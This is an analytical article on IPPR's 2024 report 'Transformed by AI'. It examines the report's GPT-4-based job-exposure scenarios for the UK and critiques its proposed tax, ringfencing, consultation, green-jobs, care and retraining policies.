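# Policy recommendations in IPPR's "Transformed by AI" report on managing job disruption

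## The report's scenarios and its case that policy decides the outcome

In March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, published *Transformed by AI*, a report on how generative AI could affect work in the United Kingdom. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that can read and create text, computer code and data. In the report, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024) argued that the technology could make millions of workers more productive or cost them their jobs, depending largely on government choices. They proposed a "job-centric industrial strategy" of tax, regulatory, skills and welfare policies to steer AI towards keeping and creating jobs.

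Carsten Jung was then a senior economist at IPPR, and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan a senior research fellow. Jung had earlier spent six years at the Bank of England, where his work included the regulation of AI in finance, according to his IPPR staff profile, *Carsten Jung*. He now leads IPPR's work on the economy and AI. IPPR is a charity, but it has close links to the Labour government. It says it has former staff in Downing Street and the cabinet, and calls itself "the practical ideas factory" behind many of the government's flagship policies (IPPR, 2026).

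### How GPT-4 scored 22,000 tasks

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan matched O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, to the UK's Labour Force Survey and arrived at 22,000 tasks. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to label each task yes or no according to whether a person in that occupation could do it at least 50 per cent faster with GPT-4 or a similar model. An occupation's "exposure" is the weighted share of its tasks labelled yes. Exposure does not mean full automation, and they wrote that a test of full automation would have given significantly lower figures.

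The report scores the tasks for exposure to two kinds of AI. "Here-and-now AI" is generative AI as it stood in early 2024, which a worker could use without changes to the firm's systems. "Integrated AI" is the same technology connected to the firm's data and software and able to carry out tasks, such as placing an order or making a booking. Based on GPT-4's answers, 11 per cent of tasks in the UK economy, weighted by hours worked, were exposed to here-and-now AI and 59 per cent to integrated AI.

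Tasks listed in the appendix show the difference between here-and-now and integrated AI. Either kind could help a marketing director analyse sales trends and make a forecast much faster. A human resources officer checking whether a company keeps to its labour agreements gains little from a chatbot, but a good deal from a system that can read the agreements and compare them with reports from staff. A carpenter fitting window frames gains from neither. Across the economy, exposure of non-repetitive cognitive and analytical work rises from 8 per cent with here-and-now AI to 72 per cent with integrated AI, while exposure of manual and technical work rises only from zero to 10 per cent.

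These figures come from GPT-4's answers about tasks rather than from timing workers. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan compared a sample of the answers with their own judgement and found 87 per cent agreement for here-and-now AI but only 76 per cent for integrated AI, which produces the larger exposure figure. Their prompt for integrated AI also told GPT-4 to answer no whenever a task involved exercising authority, usually required a lot of empathy or carried high stakes, and whenever a firm would first have to reorganise the work. The low exposure of caring and teaching work is therefore partly an assumption. They were open about these instructions, which were meant to separate what firms could do soon from what would need a change in social norms.

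The prompt also kept the model at GPT-4's level and improved only its connections. The 59 per cent figure is therefore out of date, because AI agents that fit the description of integrated AI are now in ordinary use and run on models much stronger than GPT-4. In a later IPPR paper, *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) cite an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate.

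### Three scenarios and the 40 per cent rule

Whether workers exposed to AI lose their jobs also depends on how employers use the time it saves. If AI saves a secretary ten hours a week, her employer can ask for more work from the same staff or for the same work from fewer people. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call the first augmentation and the second displacement, and their scenarios differ in how much of each occurs.

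| Scenario | Here-and-now AI: jobs lost | Here-and-now AI: output gain | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: output gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | None | £92bn (4% of GDP) | None | £305bn (13.4% of GDP) |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1% of GDP) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3% of GDP) |

In the augmentation-only scenario, every worker keeps their job, produces more or better output, and finds buyers for it. In the displacement-only scenario, total demand for goods and services does not change, fewer people produce what the whole workforce produced before, and the rest find no new work. The loss of 7.9 million jobs would be close to a quarter of the UK labour force.

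The central scenario combines displacement and augmentation. Jobs with more than 40 per cent exposure undergo displacement, producing the same output with fewer workers, while jobs with less than 40 per cent undergo augmentation, keeping all their workers and producing more. To put a monetary value on the time saved, the authors assumed that AI speeds up each exposed task by 50 per cent, leaves other tasks unchanged, and raises the value of a job's output in proportion to its wage.

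IPPR did not publish its full formula, so the following illustrative calculation uses invented occupations and exposure scores. Suppose "50 per cent faster" means one and a half times the old speed, so an exposed task takes two thirds of the time it did before.

- A hundred planners have an exposure of 39 per cent. AI saves them a third of that share of their time, or 13 per cent. They are below the line, so all hundred keep their jobs and together produce what about 115 planners produced before.
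- A hundred bookkeepers have an exposure of 42 per cent, and AI saves them 14 per cent of their time. They are above the line, so output stays where it was, 86 people are enough to produce it, and 14 lose their jobs.

If "50 per cent faster" instead means taking half the time, 21 bookkeepers lose their jobs and the planners' output rises by about 24 per cent. On either reading, AI does almost the same thing for both groups, yet the rule assigns them opposite outcomes. "Transformed by AI" gives no evidence for setting the threshold at 40 per cent, or for having one at all. High exposure might tempt an employer to cut staff, but demand for the product surely matters too, and the rule ignores how demand differs between occupations.

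The rule also shapes how the central scenario changes as AI improves. With here-and-now AI, the central scenario has about 36 per cent of the worst-case job losses and 70 per cent of the best-case gain in output. With integrated AI it has 56 per cent of the losses and 47 per cent of the gain. The balance worsens because the line stays at 40 per cent while more occupations cross it. A reader could easily take this for a finding about the economy, when it is mostly a consequence of the rule. (There is a smaller problem in the table too. £64bn comes to about 2.8 per cent of the GDP that the other rows imply, rather than 3.1 per cent.)

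All three scenarios assume that employers use AI wherever they can, which British firms are some way from doing. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reported that 32 per cent of UK businesses used AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. That figure counts any use of AI, and a firm can use AI without connecting it to its systems.

### Does policy decide the outcome?

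Jung and Srinivasa Desikan concluded from the scenarios that how AI's effects play out "hugely depends on policy choices", and that only a wide range of targeted policies could bring about the better outcomes.

The scenarios do not by themselves support the conclusion that policy decides the outcome, because none of them includes a policy, such as a tax rate, a subsidy or a rule about human oversight. They vary only in the demand for goods and services and in how employers use the time AI saves. Connecting these to government policy would require an estimate of how firms respond, such as how many posts an employer would keep for each pound of subsidy or how much automation a change in business tax would prevent. "Transformed by AI" gives no such estimate. Its scenarios show a wide range of possible outcomes, but not whether any particular measure would move the economy from one part of that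 range to another. The economy could reach the good end without new policy if cheaper services brought in enough new customers, and might not reach it even if the government adopted every policy on the list.

Demand is the harder of the two to influence. The augmentation-only scenario needs buyers for an extra 13 per cent of national output, and the authors doubted that every occupation could find them. They gave the example of copywriting, where there may be a limit to how much advertising text anyone needs. A subsidy could persuade an agency to keep its copywriters, but it would not create clients for the extra copy.

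Most of the report's case for policy comes from history and analogy. *Transformed by AI* contrasts the Green Revolution, in which governments promoted new farming methods and avoided large food shortages, with the mechanisation of British textiles, which nobody managed and which pushed women out of paid work. It notes that governments already steer innovation towards low-emission technology. It also argues, citing Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that the American and British tax systems favour automation over human labour. If that is right, government is already influencing the outcome, and the choice is which direction to push it. This seems to us the better part of the argument, and some economists who are far less worried about jobs accept the general idea. Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, writes that institutions and incentives are the main influence on how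 societies use a technology. But the argument doesn't indicate how large the effect of any policy would be.

IPPR was less careful in its publicity than in the report. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan called the scenarios tools for thinking and "not predictions", and described the displacement-only scenario as "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), the press release issued with the report, called the same scenario "a real possibility" if government did not act and left companies to their own devices. It also presented the scenarios as "depending on policy choices", although the modelling does not link them to policy. Some newspapers went further. City AM's *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years* described the central scenario as the "more likely" outcome according to IPPR and gave it a five-year horizon, although Jung and Srinivasa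 Desikan attached no probability or date to it.

Later IPPR statements still omitted the qualifications. In *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step towards turning economic stagnation*, a January 2025 statement, Jung said the earlier research had "found" the two extremes. By May 2026 IPPR was giving "up to eight million" as its estimate of the UK jobs that AI could eventually displace. That figure assumes that every exposed job is displaced, that demand stays flat and that nobody who loses a job finds another. It is an upper limit under those assumptions, so calling it an estimate is misleading.

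### Would new jobs appear in time?

The assumption economists are most likely to reject is that displaced workers find nothing else to do. Technology has eliminated occupations for two centuries without leaving most people out of work. When machines make goods cheaper, people have more to spend on other things, which creates new work. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accept this mechanism. They also agreed with those they call "sceptics" that AI had not yet had significant effects on employment. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) reports that, as late as 16 November 2026, the government still saw little evidence of employers replacing workers with AI.

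The doubts raised in "Transformed by AI" are mainly about speed. Earlier waves of automation took several decades, so children went into different occupations from their parents and few adults had to start again. Steam engines took about 120 years to spread and electricity about 60, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The report also disputes that the historical record is as comforting as people suppose. When textile work moved from homes into factories, there were fewer jobs overall, and social norms kept women out of many of them. According to research it cites by Leigh Shaw-Taylor and colleagues, women's share of employment did not return to its late eighteenth-century peak until the 1980s. Finally, the report warns that people whose jobs disappear may lack the skills for the jobs that are available, and that retraining is slow.

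The comparison of ChatGPT with steam is weaker than it looks. Adopting steam meant rebuilding a firm's processes around a new source of power, and integrated AI requires something closer to that than to opening an account on a website. The textile example is stronger because it concerns a real group of workers for whom recovery came far too late, but it is a single case and depends heavily on the norms of its time.

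Bell and Slaughter (2024) put the sceptics' case in *Britain isn't post-work*, written for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. They recalled a widely publicised claim from about a decade earlier that computers put 35 per cent of British jobs at risk. Employment then rose year after year and repeatedly reached record highs. They argued that firms' use of AI will depend on cost, culture and regulation as well as technical feasibility, and that all of these are uncertain. They thought Britain's actual problem was too little investment in robots and almost everything else.

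Bell and Slaughter note that the UK installs robots at less than a tenth of the German rate, which rather weakens their use of the employment record. If British firms bought few robots, rising employment in those years is little evidence of what happens when firms adopt a technology widely. The record does show that a forecast based on technical potential can be badly wrong about timing, and IPPR's scenarios are open to the same criticism.

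David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that birth rates have fallen so far that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs. He also argues that most present-day occupations are specialities created by innovation or rising incomes. Air traffic controllers, for example, did not exist before aircraft. He sees AI as a tool that extends what trained people can do, and one that could let nurses or paralegals make decisions now left to doctors and lawyers.

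Autor's essay is more guarded than Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest when they present him as concluding that this time will not be different. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He adds that no economic law makes new work offset automation, that recent evidence suggests automation is outpacing new work, and that the people who lose out are unlikely to be the ones who gain. He was also writing about AI chiefly as an adviser to a human decision-maker, and that description fits less well when an agent works alone for hours.

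The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) offers a rival set of scenarios for the UK, in which AI displaces workers but also creates demand for them as the economy grows. The institute estimated that AI would ultimately displace between 1 and 3 million jobs, with a peak of 60,000 to 275,000 a year, compared with an average of about 450,000 job losses a year in the UK over the previous decade. It expected the effect on unemployment to peak in the low hundreds of thousands and then fade. Its most likely gain in national income, 11 per cent by 2050, is close to IPPR's best case, but the two think tanks' scenarios differ enormously on jobs. Much of the difference comes from whether displaced workers can find new work and how quickly firms adopt AI. The institute's figures also have a weakness, because they draw on past rates of job losses and leave out human-level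 AI, which it thought was still some decades away.

IPPR was once closer to the sceptics. In an earlier discussion paper, *Managing automation*, it expected "jobs reallocated rather than eliminated" and wanted policy to speed up automation. Jung's later position falls somewhere between the two. He told PoliticsHome that without government intervention things "might eventually be OK", but that the transition could be "quite brutal for some people". This claim is more modest and more defensible than the displacement-only scenario because it requires only a gap of some years between the loss of old jobs and the arrival of new ones. Autor would probably not dispute that such a gap can occur.

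### Three pillars and nine policies

The policy framework makes most sense as a response to the assumptions behind the scenarios. Its first pillar would steer employers towards using the time AI saves to augment workers rather than displace them. The second is meant to ensure that new jobs exist and that people can move into them. The third covers income and working hours for people whom the first two don't help enough. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan thought that a new central institution would probably have to coordinate all three.

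"Transformed by AI" gives each policy a rough time to take effect, but doesn't say how many years "short", "medium" or "long" might mean. Only two of the nine policies are short-term, and retraining, which governments tend to try first, is the slowest. This is part of the report's case for ministers to start before the damage is visible. The report gives no costs or order of priority, and leaves detailed guidance on each policy to future work. The table below lists the policies and their times in the report's order.

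| Pillar | Policy | What it could involve | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect existing jobs and ensure gains for workers | Actions to augment jobs | Incentives for firms to turn productivity gains into employment | Medium |
| | Ringfence tasks for human involvement | Preventing redesigns of work that aim at job cuts | Medium |
| | Change fiscal incentives | Ending tax advantages for automation; perhaps augmentation subsidies | Short |
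| Boost new tasks and jobs, and support job transitions | Encourage jobs with low-exposure tasks | Subsidies or tax incentives | Medium |
| | Retraining and upskilling | Guidance and support for major career changes | Long |
| | Competition policy | Help for smaller firms to adopt AI | Medium |
| Address the fallout from lower labour demand | Shorter working time | Fiscal incentives or stronger labour law | Short |
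| | Tax the gains from automation | AI taxes or wealth taxes | Medium |
| | Social security reform, universal basic income | A larger safety net | Medium |

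## Protecting existing jobs through tax, ringfenced tasks and worker consultation

Under the first pillar, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted government to use tax and subsidies to encourage employers to keep staff, and to ringfence some tasks so that people stay involved in them. They also hoped unions would win workers a share of the gains. They developed the ringfencing idea over several pages and gave the other two only a few sentences each.

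### Tax and augmentation subsidies

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan claim that the tax system favours automation, but they gave no British figures. To check the claim for a single job, the table below compares a £30,000 salary with £30,000 of software at 2026–27 tax rates, for a profitable company that pays corporation tax at the main rate of 25 per cent. Employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15 per cent of salary above £5,000.

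| | Employee | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or price | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Employer National Insurance | £3,750 | None |
| Cost before corporation tax | £33,750 | £30,000 |
| Corporation tax saved | £8,438 | £7,500 |
| Final cost | £25,312 | £22,500 |

The whole difference in tax between wages and software comes from National Insurance. A company can deduct the full cost of either from its taxable profit. It deducts a software subscription as a running cost, and a licence bought outright through a capital allowance called full expensing. Capital allowances therefore give software no advantage over wages, although a company that borrows to buy the software does slightly better because it can also deduct the interest.

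The gap differs between employers. Small firms can set an Employment Allowance against their first £10,500 of National Insurance, so a firm with only two such employees would usually pay none. For banks and insurers, the tax system may favour employing a person over buying software, because they often cannot reclaim most of the 20 per cent VAT on software, which would be £6,000 in this example. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expected integrated AI to transform the jobs of finance officers and brokers, among others.

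For most employers the gap has grown since IPPR published the report. In March 2024 employers paid 13.8 per cent of salary above £9,100, or £2,884 on the same job. The Labour government raised the rate and lowered the threshold in April 2025, the opposite of what IPPR had recommended.

The best-known evidence of a wider tax bias towards automation comes from the United States. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, including taxes on both workers and employers. Equipment and software faced about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4 per cent, which in the UK would mean more than a million jobs. But the model describes the American economy before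 generative AI, and the gain comes from rebalancing taxes across the economy, a much bigger change than adding a subsidy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, included tax reform among nine policy directions that could encourage AI that makes workers' skills more valuable.

A tax gap only changes decisions that were already close. Suppose the software in the example could do the entire £30,000 job. The tax gap makes the software the cheaper option only if its price is between £30,000 and £33,750. If the price is £5,000, the employer will buy it with or without the tax advantage. Saving the post would then take a subsidy of £28,750 a year, unless the employee could use the software to produce something extra that customers wanted. AI is often cheap compared with a salary, so closing the gap would probably save fewer jobs than the word "bias"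 implies. There is still a good case for closing it, because automation within that narrow price range eliminates a job and saves the firm little except tax.

Removing the tax advantage is harder than the report's "short" timescale implies. Ministers expected the 2025 increase in National Insurance to raise more than £20 billion a year before any effect on pay and hiring, so reversing it would leave a large gap in the budget. Ending full expensing would discourage every kind of investment, and Bell and Slaughter thought the British economy's problem was already too little investment. It would also leave much AI spending unaffected, since firms usually pay for AI by subscription or by use and could still deduct the cost as a running expense.

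A different problem with augmentation subsidies is how a tax authority would tell augmentation from automation. For example, a law firm might buy a document review system. In the first year, its paralegals use it to take on more cases. In the second year, four of them leave and the firm doesn't replace them. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, would see the same invoice in both years.

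Studying the technology more closely would not help much. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of technological change and regard only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, as unambiguously good for workers. Another kind makes existing workers more productive, but whether that helps them depends on the circumstances. If customers don't want more of the product, the firm needs fewer staff.

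HMRC could instead base the subsidy on results, paying firms that adopt AI and keep their headcount. This fits IPPR's definition of augmentation better, but much of the money would go to growing firms that would have kept their staff anyway. A firm that had to cut staff after losing a big customer would also lose its subsidy, and one that wanted to cheat could move work to contractors. The UK's tax relief for research and development is a discouraging precedent. It also depends on how firms describe their own activities, and HMRC estimated that error and fraud accounted for about a sixth of it in 2020–21.

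A training subsidy would be simpler to run, because a tax inspector can check whether a course took place and nobody would have to classify software. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, reported a call for such a subsidy, a Skills Tax Credit. However, an employer could still train half its staff to use AI and dismiss the rest.

Some economists doubt that governments can steer AI in this way. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans and describes the effects of technology on jobs as unpredictable and the result of millions of business decisions. This objection is stronger against subsidies for chosen kinds of AI than against equal tax treatment, which does not require officials to predict anything. IPPR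 has kept both ideas. Joseph Evans, a research fellow there, argued in British Safety Council's *Why AI presents benefits and risks for jobs, wellbeing and society* that tax and subsidy schemes should reward firms for raising productivity rather than for automating roles, but he did not explain how officials would tell the two apart.

### Ringfenced tasks

Ringfencing avoids that problem by starting from the task instead of the technology. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggested that people should stay involved in five kinds of task, though they might still use AI. Several of these overlap with the tasks involving authority, empathy or high stakes that GPT-4 was instructed to label "no".

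| Kind of task | Examples | Did the prompt already exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and trust | Leadership, mentoring, negotiation, therapy | Mostly, because of authority or empathy |
| Ethical sensitivity and moral judgement | Social work, counselling | Mostly, because of empathy or high stakes |
| Creative originality | Novels, music, commissioned paintings | No |
| High-stakes decisions | Diagnosis, court rulings, safety in aviation and nuclear energy | Yes |
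| Complex problems in changing conditions | Business strategy, research, emergency response | Partly; emergencies carry high stakes, but much research and strategy does not |

A task labelled "no" adds nothing to the 7.9 million jobs lost in the displacement-only scenario. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, the scenario already assumes that people keep making diagnoses and counselling patients, so a law requiring them to do so would barely change the total.

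Creative work and business strategy offer more room to reduce the figure. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that 65 per cent of the tasks of authors, writers and translators were exposed even to here-and-now AI. Organisational and strategic tasks were the most exposed to integrated AI, at 78 per cent. But they wanted to protect only deeply personal or innovative creative work, which is a small part of what most writers and translators do for a living. It is also hard to see why the government should insist that a person write a company's business plan. None of the five kinds covers the invoices, records and routine enquiries that fill many of the most exposed jobs.

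Ringfencing makes more sense as protection against later automation than as a way to prevent the job losses in the scenarios. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expected AI to transform the work of teachers and doctors only in a third phase, after social norms and regulations had changed. A ringfence would keep those norms in place, or at least force a public debate before anyone dropped them, which may well be worthwhile.

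"Transformed by AI" describes ringfencing as a continuous cycle within each organisation. In the design stage, businesses, unions, policymakers and perhaps citizens' juries would agree on criteria for human involvement. The organisation would then arrange its work and software to support human decisions, which might include withholding some data from AI companies. During implementation, it would publish a description of how jobs had changed, and a public body would track such changes across the economy. In the improvement stage, reviewers would ask whether the criteria were right and whether the changes had achieved their aims. Government would support this process with regulation, tax incentives, digital infrastructure and spending on skills.

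The proposal doesn't specify who would decide when an employer and a union disagreed. One of the suggested criteria is "simply the desire to keep humans working" on a task, which could justify ringfencing almost any task. For example, a union and an employer could reasonably disagree about whether to use it to protect the work of payroll clerks.

In August 2025 Illinois ringfenced therapy by prohibiting anyone from offering it through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law shows that a government can ringfence a task quickly when there is already a licensed profession and a regulator to enforce the rules. Nobody needs a licence to process invoices, so a similar rule for office work would need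 new definitions and a new enforcer.

The UK, by contrast, loosened its limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Data protection law had barred organisations from making most significant decisions about a person by computer alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The act permits many more of these decisions, for example on a loan or a job application, if the organisation tells the person and lets them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

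Human review on request is much cheaper than human involvement in every case, but it supports far fewer jobs. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and a person needs half an hour to consider each one. Considering them all would take about 30 full-time staff. If only 2 per cent of applicants asked for a review, one person could do the work with time to spare. A ringfence protects jobs by requiring paid human time, so a government cannot cut that cost without protecting fewer jobs.

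Jung and Srinivasa Desikan partly acknowledged this. They cited the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which people spend a growing share of their money on services that still need human time as technology makes some products cheaper. They welcomed the effect because it would create jobs in education and healthcare. But unlike office work, those services would not become cheaper, and UK taxpayers would pay much of the cost through the NHS and state schools.

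### Consultation, a levy and portable benefits

Workers who keep their jobs may not share in the productivity gains from AI. In the central scenario with here-and-now AI, productivity rises by 35 per cent in secretarial occupations and 32 per cent in customer service. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noted that wages could rise as much, or not at all if owners kept the gains as profit. Citing the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, they briefly suggested that consulting workers when employers introduce AI would let workers negotiate pay increases that match the productivity gains.

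Many workers are in a poor position to negotiate. The Resolution Foundation's *Take it or leave it* reports that 14 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers had significant influence over decisions affecting their job in 2024, down from 23 per cent in 1992. IPPR took this imbalance more seriously in its later work. In June 2025 it urged ministers to legislate for a right to negotiate over surveillance at work, and in May 2026 it published Evans's *Strike while AI is hot*, which contains a much broader set of proposals.

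Evans proposed a legal duty on employers to tell staff how they use AI and to consult them, or even negotiate, before introducing it. He also wanted new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. For people who would gain little from workplace rights, he proposed "portable benefits" that stay with a worker who changes jobs. A worker support levy, with automatic enrolment, would finance a shared fund. Each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on services such as training, legal help or union membership from organisations that met set standards.

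IPPR supported the proposals with a survey in which one in five workers said AI was making their job worse, one in 25 said they had lost a job because of it, and half had no say in decisions about AI at work. Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* puts the share whose jobs had become worse at 21 per cent and adds that 20 per cent said their working lives had improved, a finding IPPR's press release left out.

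The data appear to come from Organise's *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), which uses the same answer wording. Organise, a platform where workers campaign together, ran two surveys of 2,000 users each in November 2025. It describes the respondents as representative by sector, type of employment, gender, disability and job level. But people who join a campaigning platform probably have more grievances than other workers, and matching them by sector or gender doesn't correct for that.

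The job-loss figure is the hardest to accept. Four per cent of the UK workforce would be more than a million people, and Evans wrote that the macroeconomic evidence does not show AI replacing people en masse. The finding that workers have little influence is more believable. Organise found that 51.5 per cent of respondents learned of decisions about AI only after they were made, and another 22.2 per cent had little say. Even if the true figures are somewhat lower, consultation is far from universal.

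The same survey suggests that workers have higher priorities than consultation. When asked what they needed to feel supported, 29 per cent chose fair pay and job security, 24 per cent chose protection from unfair uses of AI, and only 16 per cent chose a say in how their employer used it. Giving workers a say has wider support in principle. About Manchester's *TUC calls for step change in UK approach to AI* reports a TUC poll in which half the public wanted workers and unions to have an equal say with business on the future of AI, while 17 per cent were opposed.

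The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) found that AI adoption was associated with higher pay, especially for lower-paid workers, and that the gains were strongest where workers had a meaningful voice. This does not show that consultation raises pay, because well-run firms may both consult their staff and pay them more.

Evidence on worker directors is stronger and less favourable to IPPR's case. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared German companies founded just before a 1994 reform, which had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, with companies founded just after it, which did not. Worker directors had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. If anything, they increased investment, which should reassure employers who fear that sharing control would deter it.

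British employers' more immediate complaint is cost, and Eastern Eye notes that business groups were already warning about rising employment costs under Labour's wider employment reforms. A duty to consult would also add delay, and Parliament would have to decide which uses of AI counted, since so much office software now includes it. Eastern Eye describes the proposed duty as limited to systems that could significantly affect jobs or working conditions. That seems manageable for a large firm but would be more of a burden for a small one without a personnel department.

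Consultation also leaves out some of the people with most to lose. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan observed that companies tend to respond to AI by hiring less rather than by dismissing staff, citing IBM's pause in recruiting for back-office jobs. They also found that entry-level jobs are more exposed than senior ones. Employers consult the staff they already have, so a school leaver whom nobody hires has no say. Existing staff might even accept a hiring freeze in return for keeping their own jobs and getting a pay rise.

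Portable benefits would reach some of the people whom consultation misses, particularly freelancers. One of Organise's respondents, a freelance translator, had lost most of their work to AI and had no employer to negotiate with. The effect of the levy would depend heavily on who paid it. If employers paid it on wages, it would raise the cost of hiring people but not the price of software. At £10 a month per worker, the sum that Organise asked its users to imagine spending, the levy would add £120 a year to the £3,750 National Insurance gap that the 2024 report proposed closing. That is a small increase, but a levy large enough to pay for serious retraining would add substantially more.

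## Creating jobs and moving workers into them

The second pillar is for workers whose jobs disappear despite the tax changes and ringfences. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan first estimated whether the remaining jobs in their central scenario could absorb these workers.

### Matching displaced workers to other jobs

For each displaced job, IPPR set aside the tasks that AI could speed up and compared the remaining tasks with those in surviving jobs. This "job similarity metric" used neural embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists. IPPR also matched jobs by seniority, so that a clerk would not become a finance director. It then assigned the displaced workers to the most similar surviving jobs and counted how many went into each.

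Elementary administration, the most junior kind of office work, would receive more than 75 newcomers for every 100 existing workers, and some hospitality jobs would receive about 50. In one of the largest flows, an estimated 140,000 people would move from back-office administration into transport and distribution management. Another 120,000 would move from customer service into shop work.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed that demand in the receiving jobs would not rise, so at least 175 people would compete for every 100 posts in elementary administration. They expected this to push wages down, and suggested that employers could share the work by shortening hours. If the work were shared equally, a 37-hour week would shrink to about 21 hours. Wages in the most junior jobs cannot fall much, because many are already close to the legal minimum, which has been £12.71 an hour for adults since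 April 2026. Many of the extra applicants would therefore probably end up unemployed or working part-time.

These inflows probably come from the milder version of the central scenario. The report doesn't specify which version it used, but the two flows above make up nearly half of the 545,000 jobs lost to here-and-now AI and only 6 per cent of the 4.4 million lost to integrated AI. If the inflows do come from the milder version, integrated AI would displace far more people and leave fewer jobs for them to move into.

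The metric covers only tasks and seniority, not qualifications or where people live. It places barristers and judges among the occupations with the largest inflows, although both jobs require years of legal training. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The report is more convincing on the general point that people who lose office jobs tend to look for similar ones, which can fill up quickly.

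### Green jobs

More demand for workers in other jobs would ease the disruption. IPPR called for new "automation-safe jobs" in its press release, and in the report it looked for them first in the green economy. It found that green jobs are less exposed to AI because they involve more manual and interpersonal tasks than other jobs. This result is largely due to the scoring, which treated tasks that need a physical presence as unexposed and did not account for what robots might do.

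Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wrote that a green industrial strategy could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030, about a sixth of the 4.4 million lost in the central scenario. They accepted that this might not be enough, and that some displaced workers would lack the skills for manual and technical work. The 725,000 figure was the top of a range from the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser. The bottom was 135,000 jobs, which would replace only 3 per cent of the losses.

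A later official projection falls between the two. In its Clean Energy Jobs Plan, published in October 2025, the government expected employment in clean energy to rise from about 440,000 in 2023 to 860,000 in 2030. The projection covers a different set of industries from the committee's estimate, and people already hold some of the new jobs. The plan's priority occupations include electricians, plumbers and welders. These trades take years to learn, so a payroll clerk in her fifties may be unlikely to move into them.

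Advances in robotics have also made it less safe to assume that manual work is protected from automation. Some robots now use models related to those behind chatbots, which lets them follow spoken instructions and handle unfamiliar objects. In 2025 humanoid robots made by Figure, an American company, spent months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A battery factory could use similar machines. Insulating old houses is harder to automate because every house is different, so green jobs in construction are probably safer than those in manufacturing, though neither is sure to last the whole career of someone who starts training now.

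### Social occupations and the cost of care

As a thought experiment, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also considered an industrial strategy for "social occupations", which they defined as jobs in which at least 40 per cent of tasks, weighted by hours, are interpersonal or communicative. Their examples include social workers, mental health nurses, sports coaches and secondary school teachers. They argued that many people are isolated and that care and mental health services have to ration staff time, while vacancies go unfilled because the work is badly paid.

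"Transformed by AI" describes two ways to expand this kind of work. Government could use AI to cut the paperwork in existing jobs, leaving a social worker, for example, more time for clients. That would improve the service but not create new jobs. Or it could fund more jobs through subsidies or tax incentives, and make them more attractive with better pay, recognised qualifications and a route to promotion.

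"Transformed by AI" predicts that social work of this kind will grow as a share of GDP because of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose office workers and carers both earn £15 an hour, and AI doubles what an office worker produces. If office pay also doubles, care providers must offer about £30 an hour or lose their staff, even though carers provide no more care per hour than before. A household that used to spend equal amounts on office services and care, and still buys the same quantity of each, now spends twice as much on care as on office services.

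In this example, care rises from half of the household's spending to two thirds, but no extra carers are hired. New jobs appear only if people spend some of their higher income on more care. The mechanism also depends on rising pay in other work, which forces care providers to pay more. But in the report's matching exercise, displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs and push pay down. The cost disease fits the augmentation-only scenario much better than the central one, but the second pillar is hardly necessary under augmentation only.

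A carer who works 37 hours a week on the adult minimum wage costs an employer about £27,000 a year, including National Insurance. A million more carers would cost around £27bn a year, mostly public money, before pensions, managers or any increase in pay. They would replace less than a quarter of the jobs lost in the central scenario. The government would recover some of the money through income tax and lower benefit payments, and the rest would have to come from taxes such as those in the third pillar.

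Funding a post does not guarantee that anyone will take it. Adult social care in England had about 111,000 vacancies in 2024–25, according to the workforce data body Skills for Care. More people would presumably apply for care jobs if AI made office jobs scarce, but improving the jobs would be a better way to attract them.

### Retraining and a National Employment Service

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan thought people moving into social occupations would need retraining, because these occupations are not very similar to the jobs at risk. They suggested a National Employment Service, an idea from earlier IPPR work, to show people which career changes were realistic and how to train for them.

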